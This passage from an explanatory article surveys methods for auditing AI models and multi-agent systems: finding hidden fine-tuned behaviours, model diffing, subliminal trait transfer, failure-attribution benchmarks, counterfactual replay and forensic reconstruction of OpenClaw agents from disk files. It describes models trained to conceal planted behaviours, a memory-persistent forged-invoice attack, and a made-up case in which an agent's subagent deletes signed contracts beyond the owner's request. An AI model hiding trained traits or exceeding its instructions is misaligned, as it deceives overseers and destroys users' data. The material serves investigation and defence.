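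A single planted objective may also be unusually easy or hard to find. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled the behaviour with documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and could submit ten guesses. When the agent used ordinary chat, its guesses included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by giving the model many varied openings of plain text to continue.

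Success rates varied greatly with the training method. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained with documents. On models trained with demonstrations and the stronger concealment method, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. So a failed audit is weak evidence that an earlier owner left nothing behind, particularly when the investigator doesn't know how that owner trained the model.

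### Reading fine-tuning from the differences between two models

An investigator who has both the suspect and the model it came from can subtract one from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked at activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as they process text. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions:

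$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x^{(n)}) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x^{(n)})\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at position $j$, $x^{(n)}$ is a text sample, and $N$ is 10,000. To interpret the result, the researchers converted it into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. A model with false beliefs about baking began to write about a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

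Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent that saw the differences and could give each pair of models five prompts identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that had 50 prompts but didn't see the differences did so in 39%. The agent that saw the differences got most of the details right for only 30% of the models. In a smaller test, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a much earlier version, from before its developer had turned it into a chatbot. This would help an investigator who can download the original public model but doesn't have the version that the previous owner started from.

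The 33 models were easy cases, however, because their trainers had used examples on a single narrow subject. The traces faded when Minder and colleagues added even one unrelated sample for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts, none of the agents could reliably name the subject any more. The kind of broad training that makes a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. If a contractor had trained the shop's agent on varied customer conversations, this method might find no trace of that training.

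*Diff Mining*, from August 2026, copes better with mixed data and does not need activations. Kocher and colleagues compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before the software turns them into probabilities. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^{v}(x) = \ell^{v}_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^{v}_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. The investigator calculates this for every token in the vocabulary at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, notes the 100 tokens that fine-tuning has raised most at each position, and counts which tokens come up most often. The method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

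Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a public copy of the auditing-game model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The list included tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted claims, among them "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. With Spanish and multilingual texts, it included words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. Kocher and colleagues could check these results against the planted claims. An investigator who didn't know the claims would see that fine-tuning had made "chocolate" more likely but not why, and would still have to question the model about recipes. The method also needs the scores for the full vocabulary, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

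### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even when the previous owner's training data survives, reading it may not explain a model's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports one such case. In the set-up, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model, usually a copy of the same original model without the prompt, on the remaining answers. When they later ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

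The information seems to lie in which numbers the teacher chose. The prompt about cats slightly changes the teacher's odds of writing one digit instead of another. Nief and colleagues report that other researchers found the effect depended on the places where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens, and that it disappeared when those places were left out of training. A person reading the lists would see only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even an investigator who correctly traced the behaviour to that data would not understand the connection. The same problem could arise if a contractor fine-tuned the shop's agent on another agent's messages, since a search of those messages for bad advice about refunds might find none. Exchanging messages alone would not have this effect, because it does not change either agent's weights.

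Later work found the effect in more cases but also made it look fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. They transferred several animal preferences that Cloud and colleagues had not, but only at certain ranks, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after fine-tuning Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at rank 32. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

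| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The two prompts differ only in the name and maker of the assistant. A new operator who replaced the old system prompt could therefore unknowingly hide an inherited trait, and an auditor who tested the model only under the new prompt would probably miss it. The auditor would do better to test the model under several prompts, including its default and any that survive from earlier operators.

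Nief and colleagues' title overstates their evidence on one point. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose inner workings OpenAI did not disclose. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that the service is no longer available for those models, so nobody can now repeat the experiments in their original form. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), but it does not always require closely related models. Researchers have also transferred traits between different models by using questions on a broad range of subjects.

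Comparing models can reveal a trait that reading the training data does not. One of the 33 models Minder and colleagues studied was a Qwen student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists. Their agent identified this preference from activation differences alone, without questioning the model. This was only one student, with a strong and simple preference, but it suggests that an investigator who has suspicious training data and no visible explanation should also examine the weights.

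### Why the weights do not identify an owner

None of these methods would identify the shop's first contractor. A lineage test can link the model to a published ancestor, but anyone could have downloaded that ancestor. Traces of fine-tuning are sometimes more specific. If the model gave unusually high scores to the name of a product that only one company had worked on, that company would be an obvious one to question, though someone else might have trained the model on the company's documents. The weights also contain no dates. A match with a model released in May shows that the two models are related, but the shop's contractor could have received the weights at any time after they existed, and the fine-tuning could have happened before or after that.

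Past prompts are even harder to recover. If the contractor only wrote instructions and never trained the model, the model's weights are unchanged, and no test can find a difference. The cat experiments are a partial exception, because the teacher's preference came from a system prompt and reached the student's weights through training on the teacher's answers. Even then, an investigator might recover the preference but not the instruction that produced it. The wording and date of an old prompt have to come from other evidence, such as configuration backups and memory files.

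## 2025 to 2026: Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

A model's weights hold no record of who wrote what and when, but the log of a multi-agent run usually does. The trouble with such a log is its length. It can contain hundreds of messages and tool calls, most of them harmless, and the mistake that everyone notices is often a late result of one that nobody noticed. Failure attribution is the task of taking the full record of a failed run and naming the responsible agent and the decisive step, where the run went wrong. (If the log doesn't give the author of each step, an investigator has to infer that first.)

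Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and suppose that agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Now imagine replacing that mistake with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones change accordingly. Call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the correction would have turned failure into success:

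$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}))$$

The result is 1 for a decisive mistake and 0 for any other.

Several mistakes in one run may meet this condition, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. Suppose a user wants a city's population in 2025. A planning agent mistakenly asks for the 2015 figure, a search agent finds it, and a writing agent reports it. Correcting either later agent would also have led to the right answer, but the planning agent's request came first, so it is the decisive step.

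### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, has 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer real-world questions that often required searching the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and some run to 130 steps.

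Three experts spent more than 84 hours in total on the labels for Who&When. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels, and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. Often several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the systems to check. A perfect score on Who&When would therefore mean agreeing with the experts on every label, and the experts could be wrong about the cause.

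Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model read a log:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

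With GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Both scores have since been surpassed. The table shows GPT-4o's results without being given the correct answer to the question, which an investigator often wouldn't have. The last row is from October 2026, when Liao, Zhai and colleagues used the same model with a better method (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*).

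| Method | Short logs, right agent | Short logs, right step | Long logs, right agent | Long logs, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

On short logs, all three original methods were worse than guessing at finding the step that caused the failure. Letting the model read the whole log at once helped it find the responsible agent, probably because it could compare what all the agents had done. Having it read step by step worked better for finding the step in long logs, but every method scored close to zero on the longest ones.

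### Better scores, mostly on easier logs

Liao and colleagues first have the model find the step where the failure becomes visible. The model then works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, follows those links backwards, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces at most four candidates, and the model predicts which correction would have prevented the failure, without rerunning anything to check.

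Newer models also do better without elaborate methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs and the right step in 35.7%. The older Opus 4.8 named the right step in 39.3%. All the scores for long logs are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used only 28 of them, in which case the two models' step scores differ by a single log.

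*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the best result on all 184 logs, using software that was given the correct answers to the tasks. The software starts from the final result and selects earlier steps by following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names and phrases that recur. A model then reads the selected steps in detail and the rest in outline. This method found the right step in 46.7% of logs with GLM-5.3-Flash and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. When GLM was given the full text of every step instead, its accuracy fell to 39.1%. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, the software worked without the correct answers. It found the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%.

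Methods have scored much higher on artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The labels are far more trustworthy than expert guesses because the makers know where they put the error and that it changed the outcome. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small statistical model to rank the steps of a log by their words and fragments of words. The model found 90.9% of the injected errors but only 27.1% of the decisive steps in TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures.

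Injected errors may be easier to recognise. Duan and colleagues found that their model still located 86.8% of them when the task was hidden and the meaningful words in the log were masked. This suggests that the model was detecting a pattern that injection leaves in the text rather than following the reasoning. On software frameworks not seen in training, the model got 49.0% overall, slightly worse than always choosing the last step. Another trained model shows a similar drop. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model found 63.3% of the steps in a benchmark called TracerTraj, but Duan and colleagues measured 18.8% for it on TraceElephant.

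An investigator can reasonably use these tools to decide where to start reading, but on natural failures with long logs, the tools still identify the wrong step more than half the time.

### Tracing the basis of one action

An audit may concern a single action, even one in a successful run. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an airline's agent that cancels a booking. An auditor might ask which rule allowed the cancellation (the answer is in the airline's policy) or where the reservation number came from (the customer's request). A method that returns one "most important" step cannot answer both questions correctly, so their system takes the auditor's question as part of its input. It returns the source, which is the step where the relevant rule or information first took effect, and the later steps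 that carried it to the action.

The auditor doesn't need access to the model that acted. Small open models read the log instead, in the following way:

1. Software writes an alternative to the action that leaves out whatever the auditor asked about, such as going ahead without that reservation number.
2. A small model reads the log and chooses between the real action and the alternative. It does this twice with the labels swapped, to cancel any preference for option A or B.
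3. For each token $i$ in the log, the software calculates $a_i$, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that token's numerical representation would shift the choice.
4. It raises the scores of tokens whose meaning is close to the auditor's question: $w_i = a_i \exp(R_i/\kappa)$, where $R_i$ is the similarity and $\kappa$ controls how much it counts.
5. It adds up the scores within each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't win just by being long.

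Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, the method treats it as the source of the failure. If not, a slightly larger model picks from their top three candidates.

To test this, Liu and colleagues built A³Bench, which has 1,396 audit questions about simulated agent runs. On 1,041 of them, their system found the labelled source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tried (none of which is current any more). The average hides large differences between kinds of question:

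| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in the tool call come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the system got the origin of a value wrong, it usually picked a later mention of the same value. In the refund case, it might pick the step where the agent repeated a delivery date instead of the step where the customer first gave it. The percentages also depend on labels that were sometimes debatable. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was plausible, and then had to agree on one.

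Liu and colleagues warn that the recovered chains describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish what caused the action inside the model or who was responsible. Their results support this warning, since some small models that were worse at reproducing the agent's actions were better at finding the labelled sources. The method therefore seems to detect which parts of a log are relevant to an action, and a part can be relevant without having influenced the model that acted.

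### Following a harmful input through memory and messages

A failure is hard to trace through a chronological log when a harmful input stays in memory for weeks and then passes to another agent. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the evidence as a graph called Agent-BOM. One layer of nodes represents the lasting parts of the system (models, prompts, tools, code, knowledge sources and persistent memory), and a second represents what happened during a run (inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results). Directed links connect the nodes, for example from a memory file to the context it was loaded into, or from one agent's message to another agent's goal. Nodes and links also include security details, such as where something came from and whether anyone authorised it.

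Suppose a purchasing agent reads a forged invoice in March and saves the bank details in its memory. In May a new session loads the note, the agent sends the details to a payments agent, and the payments agent transfers money to the wrong account. An audit of the graph has four stages:

1. Find an entry point, here the suspicious transfer.
2. Trace backwards, from the transfer to the message, the memory note and the invoice.
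3. Trace forwards from the invoice, to find any other notes, messages or payments that it reached.
4. Check the details along each path. Did the invoice come from a trusted source? Did a person confirm the new account?

An investigator who has found the invoice can easily neglect forward tracing, but without it the same bank details might remain in another agent's memory. Li and colleagues built the graph from live runs of OpenClaw and used it to reconstruct four composite attacks, including one that persisted through memory across sessions and one that spread between agents. These cases show that the graph can represent such attacks, but four chosen cases are too few to show how often an auditor would find one in a year of ordinary records.

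The links also differ in reliability. A program can record with certainty that a session loaded a memory file. A link from reasoning to a decision is less certain, because it rests on the model's chain of thought. Even a complete path from invoice to payment shows only that the bank details could have influenced the transfer, since the payments agent might have gotten the same details elsewhere.

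### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

The log of a single failed run is also weak evidence because whatever looks wrong in it may be just as common in runs that succeed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 kinds, covering faulty system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the study highlights that design and coordination problems do as much harm as individual models' errors. The categories are useful for describing failures and noticing which kinds recur. But Cemri and colleagues also found that failures of checking often appear in successful runs, so a failed run with inadequate checking may have failed for some other reason.

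FAMAS, which Ge and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses repeated runs to address this. It adapts spectrum analysis, a technique from software debugging that ranks parts of a program by how much more often they are active when the program fails. For agents, an investigator repeats the task many times, sorts the runs into failures and successes, and looks for actions that are typical of the failures. One standard score from software debugging, known as Ochiai, shows how this works:

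$$S(e) = \frac{f_e}{\sqrt{F\,(f_e + p_e)}}$$

Here $F$ is the number of failed runs, and $f_e$ and $p_e$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action $e$. Suppose 12 of 20 runs fail. An action that occurs in ten failures and one success scores 0.87, while one that occurs in six failures and six successes scores 0.50.

The repeated runs are expensive, as Liao and colleagues point out, and FAMAS needs the correct answer to the task. It also can't separate causes from consequences by itself. If an agent tends to apologise after something goes wrong, apologies will be far more common in failed runs and get a high score.

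### Counterfactual replay

To separate causes from consequences, an investigator has to change something. In counterfactual replay, the investigator restores the system to a recorded point, changes one thing, lets the agents continue, and compares the outcomes with those of unchanged reruns.

Suppose that a team of agents prepares a price quotation. The research agent tells the quoting agent that a part costs £40, although £40 is the price of a box of ten, and the quotation is far too high. The investigator restores the system to the moment before the quoting agent reads this message and lets it continue 20 times. The quotation is wrong in 18 of them. The investigator restores the same moment again, replaces the message with one that gives the correct price, and runs the system another 20 times. This time 6 are wrong. The estimated effect of the message is the difference between the two failure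 rates:

$$\hat{E} = \hat{p}_{\text{original}} - \hat{p}_{\text{replaced}} = \frac{18}{20} - \frac{6}{20} = 0.60$$

In other words, the wrong message raised the chance of failure by about 60 percentage points. With $n$ runs in each group, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{\text{original}}(1-\hat{p}_{\text{original}})}{n} + \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{replaced}}(1-\hat{p}_{\text{replaced}})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20}} \approx 0.12$$

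An approximate 95% confidence interval is $0.60 \pm 1.96 \times 0.12$, or 36 to 84 points. This formula is rough for so few runs. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 30 to 77 points. The message clearly mattered, but the investigator doesn't know precisely how much. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many runs.

The effect is an average over reruns, but the investigator usually wants to know about the one run that failed. If the two failure rates are exact and each rerun has its own fixed set of random draws, then 90% of these sets lead to failure with the original message and 30% with the replacement. The share that fail only with the original message must be between 60% (90 minus 30) and 70% (the share that succeed with the replacement). Dividing by the 90% that fail with the original message gives a 67–78% probability that the correct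 message would have prevented this failure. The definition in Who&When requires a yes or no answer, which often doesn't exist for a random system.

Some replay methods handle this randomness better than others. *CausalFlow* (2026) generates several corrections for a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if any correction leads to success. When outcomes vary by chance, this can wrongly identify an irrelevant step as responsible. In the quotation example, 10% of runs succeed even with the wrong message, so trying five corrections to an irrelevant step would have a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of producing at least one success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that the validation of *Causal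 Agent Replay* covers only two synthetic causal models.

The choice of replacement determines what the experiment tests. Correcting the price tests the effect of the error, while replacing the message with neutral text of the same length tests the effect of its content as a whole. An investigator can also keep the wording and change only the apparent sender. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when the same words no longer appeared as their own earlier thought. Inserting an error into a run that had none tests whether the error produces the failure.

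All these estimates depend on some assumptions about what stays the same:

- The model. Both groups of runs need the weights, system prompt and settings of the original incident. If the provider has since updated the model, the comparison may be perfectly fair and still describe the wrong model. Some investigators have no access at all, and those who examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could not query the main model involved.
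- The tools. A supplier's website may show different prices by the time of the replay. The investigator can supply the recorded responses, but a corrected message may lead the agent to make a request that it never made in the original run, and there is no recorded response to that.
- The environment. Files, databases and memory must be as they were. If the research agent had also saved the wrong price in a shared spreadsheet, correcting only the message would leave that error in place, and the replay would measure the message's direct effect and miss the rest. To measure the whole effect, the investigator would have to start before the research agent made the mistake, or correct the spreadsheet too.

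A snapshot of an environment can omit state that affects what happens after it is restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. The tools failed at random, in 5% of calls in one test and 20% in another. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in the first test and 20 in the second. The snapshots had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

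An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed this fault. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls and its final grade never changed. Nobody has yet measured whether such differences would change a real model's decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who publishes a replay to report how closely unchanged reruns match the original run. None of the replay methods they examined reports this.

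### When several agents share the fault

Naming one agent and one step assumes that a failure has one cause. If two agents in the quotation team were both supposed to check the price and neither did, correcting one omission at a time can mislead, as with the suspect lines in Grok's prompt. If either check would have caught the error, choosing the earliest mistake just blames whichever agent came first. If both checks were needed, correcting only one wouldn't prevent the failure, so neither agent appears responsible.

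*Causal Agent Replay* includes a method for dividing the effect between steps, based on Shapley values from game theory. The investigator corrects the steps in every possible order and averages how much each correction helps. Suppose two agents each skip a check, and their team fails 90% of the time with no checks and 10% with enough checks. If one check is enough, the first correction brings the whole 80-point improvement and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the whole improvement comes with the second correction. Averaged over both orders, each agent gets 40 points in either case. This division is fair but doesn't show whether the operator needs to fix one agent or both, so an investigator should also report the failure rate for each combination of corrections.

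The experts who labelled Who&When often had to choose between the mistakes of several agents, so shared faults may not be rare. Agents in a team might also share responsibility so widely that each leaves the checking to the others.

In such a team, a log may contain no step that looks wrong, even though several agents could each have raised a problem and didn't. The easiest cause for an operator to fix may then be how the team was organised, which was decided before the first message. Replacing single messages doesn't change that organisation, so to test whether it caused the failure, an investigator would have to rerun the whole task with and without an instruction that makes one agent responsible for checking.

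## Early 2026: Reconstructing a personal agent from its files and public activity

The methods for finding a faulty step start from a log that someone has already collected. When a private person's agent misbehaves, an investigator may have only the computer it ran on, or only what it posted online. Both situations arose in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run for themselves. *Autoreflection* (2026), an essay on agents that write about their own workings, dates OpenClaw to November 2025. By early February, tens of thousands of accounts supposedly belonging to such agents were active on a social network for agents.

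OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer or on a rented server. A central program, the gateway, runs continuously and connects messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp to a model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. When the owner sends a message, the agent can respond by running commands, changing files, controlling a web browser or sending email. Its standing instructions are ordinary text files. `SOUL.md` describes its personality and limits, `MEMORY.md` holds facts it should keep, and `HEARTBEAT.md` lists tasks to do when a timer wakes it. The agent can edit these files, so its instructions may change without the owner noticing.

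An investigator can find most of the agent's configuration, inputs and messages in one hidden folder on the owner's disk. The weights, and any traces earlier training left in them, stay with the model's provider.

### Comparing disks before and after each action

Gruber and Hilgert wanted to know which of OpenClaw's files record what. They installed a version from February 2026 on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk an examiner can copy at any moment. They read the program's source code to learn where it might store data. Then they carried out a series of actions, such as installing the program, sending text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having the agent start a subagent, and copied the disk after each one. If $q_i$ is the disk before action $\sigma_i$ and $q_{i+1}$ is the disk after it, the traces of that action are among the differences:

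$$q_i \xrightarrow{\;\sigma_i\;} q_{i+1}, \qquad \delta_i = \text{changes from } q_i \text{ to } q_{i+1}$$

Gruber and Hilgert used software to list every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. They filtered out changes that the operating system makes anyway, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had typed. An examiner with a seized computer has only the disk's final state, so they can't repeat this procedure, but they can use the resulting catalogue to find and interpret the files.

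Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five kinds:

| Kind of evidence | What an investigator can ask | Main sources in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How did the agent interpret the request? | Reasoning text in session transcripts |
| Configuration | What was the agent set up to be, and what could it do? | Settings file and its backups, `SOUL.md`, skill files |
| Memory | What did it know at the time? | `MEMORY.md`, daily notes, a file of facts about the user, a search index |
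| Communication | Who told it what, and what did they see in reply? | Transcripts, messaging settings, uploaded files |
| Actions | What did it do? | Tool calls and results in transcripts, records of scheduled jobs and subagents |

They tested the five kinds on AI-related traces that earlier researchers had found in AutoGen, Microsoft's multi-agent software, and in ChatGPT's mobile app. Every trace fitted one of the kinds, but this was an easy test to pass because the kinds are broad enough to hold almost anything. The test was more informative about what was missing. The AutoGen researchers had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions, partly because the software had stopped logging them and partly because nobody had treated them as kinds of evidence to look for. The list is probably most useful as a reminder of what to check.

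### Answering questions from particular files

Someone investigating an incident from three weeks ago needs the settings from that time, but the main settings file contains only today's. OpenClaw saves numbered backups of this file, each with the date of the last change. The latest version saved before the incident shows roughly what the settings were at the time. Comparing successive versions shows what changed, such as whether the owner switched to a different model or opened a new messaging channel.

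Past memory is harder to reconstruct because OpenClaw does not keep old versions of its memory files in the same way. But when the agent reads or edits a file with its tools, the session transcript records the operation and the text involved. An investigator can follow these records in sequence to rebuild what `MEMORY.md` contained on a given day, or at least the parts the agent had seen or changed. The daily notes also help because their file names include dates, and the agent has instructions to read the two most recent ones when a session starts.

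If the agent handed work to a subagent, the main transcript contains the tool call that started it, including the task and the new session's identifier, which can be used to find the subagent's own transcript. OpenClaw also keeps a short register of subagents, but by default it may remove an entry an hour after creating it. The subagent's transcript often remains on disk even after OpenClaw has deleted the session from its index. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript but leaves its contents intact.

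To find out whether an action was unprompted, the investigator first looks for a user message shortly before it. If there is none, a scheduled job may have started the action. One file lists each job's timing and instructions, and each job has a separate log of when it ran and how it ended. If the action matches these records, a timer started it. The investigator then has to search earlier transcripts for how the job was created, since the owner may have asked for it or the agent may have set it up on its own initiative.

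Transcripts also contain more than the owner saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards the final text to the messaging app but not the reasoning or tool calls. A deletion recorded in the transcript is therefore not evidence that the owner knew about it.

### One timeline, from a request to a deletion

In a made-up case, an owner finds that signed contracts have vanished from a project folder. The investigator puts together this timeline:

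| Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February, 18:40 | Edit recorded in an old transcript | After a conversation about the downloads folder, the agent adds a note to `MEMORY.md` that files untouched for 90 days can go |
| 9 March, 09:02:10 | Main transcript, with the sender's Telegram name and number | The owner asks the agent to clear old drafts out of the project folder |
| 09:02:19 | Reasoning summary in the main transcript | The agent plans to apply the 90-day rule |
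| 09:02:24 | Tool call in the main transcript | The agent starts a subagent and tells it to delete everything in the folder untouched for 90 days |
| 09:02:50 | Tool call and result in the subagent's transcript | A command deletes 46 files and finishes without an error |
| 09:03:15 | Main transcript | The agent tells the owner that the old drafts are gone |

The session identifier links the two transcripts, and another identifier links the deletion command to its result. The owner asked for only drafts to be deleted, but the subagent's task covered more than drafts. Someone with only the subagent's transcript would miss this change, because OpenClaw labels the task there as if a user had typed it.

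Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. Deleting the drafts was directly instructed. Deleting the contracts was derived from an ambiguous instruction, although the owner could reasonably object that "old drafts" wasn't very ambiguous. The February note is the most likely source of the wider rule, since it appears in the reasoning summary. An investigator would still need to rerun the agent with and without the note to estimate its effect.

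### What the disk leaves out

Some of the evidence disappears quickly. OpenClaw writes a runtime log with the start and end of each tool call. An action that appears in this log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. The log also sometimes lists the tools available to the model, which OpenClaw may not record anywhere else. But whenever OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts the agent to see how it behaves could destroy the best check on its transcripts.

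OpenClaw doesn't store the context window, but the session index sometimes lists the files that OpenClaw put into the prompt and how many characters came from each. This list may describe only the latest state. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The transcript marks where this happened, so the investigator knows when an early instruction may have dropped out of the agent's context.

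OpenClaw can save only as much reasoning as the model's provider sends it. The providers of Claude and Gemini send a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of the original, which an examiner can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful. But a summary may leave out even more than a full chain of thought does.

Transcripts also miss edits made outside the agent, such as the owner deleting a line from `MEMORY.md` in a text editor. An investigator might notice that a line the agent read one day was missing the next, with no recorded edit in between. This would suggest that someone or something other than the agent had changed the file, but it would not identify who. The file's timestamp shows only when the most recent change was made.

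Identical requests can leave different traces, so a user may have asked for a reminder even if there is no scheduled job, because the agent may have edited `HEARTBEAT.md` instead. Gruber and Hilgert examined only one version of a fast-changing program, on one operating system, and left out network traffic and the computer's working memory. The general approach should carry over to other versions, but file names and deletion rules may not.

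*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that a traceable agent needs more than ordinary logs. After the agent sends a wrong message or damages a file, an investigator should be able to determine what context it used, which step introduced the problem, and how the problem led to the outcome. OpenClaw's files often show which step was responsible and how the outcome followed, but they allow only an approximate reconstruction of the context.

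Research on agent memory has mostly neglected this problem. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that carry information between sessions, and recorded which stages of a stored memory's life each work covered. Retrieving memories was covered in 269 works and writing them in 200. Only 88 covered audit (working out how stored records contributed to an action), and 27 covered rollback (undoing the effects of a bad record). Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on auditing, deletion and recovery, so a neutral search might have found an even smaller share of works on these topics. However, they call their counts estimates, and the counts describe research papers, not how many products an auditor could work with.

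According to Ding and colleagues, audits often fail because the software didn't record enough earlier. If it didn't save where a memory came from, or which memories an action relied on, an auditor can see only the memory's current contents. Summarising old notes makes this worse, since a summary can keep a fact but lose its source. Users may not be able to supply the missing information either. Ding and colleagues cite an examination of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the systems had created without the user's authorisation.

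### The agent that attacked a programmer

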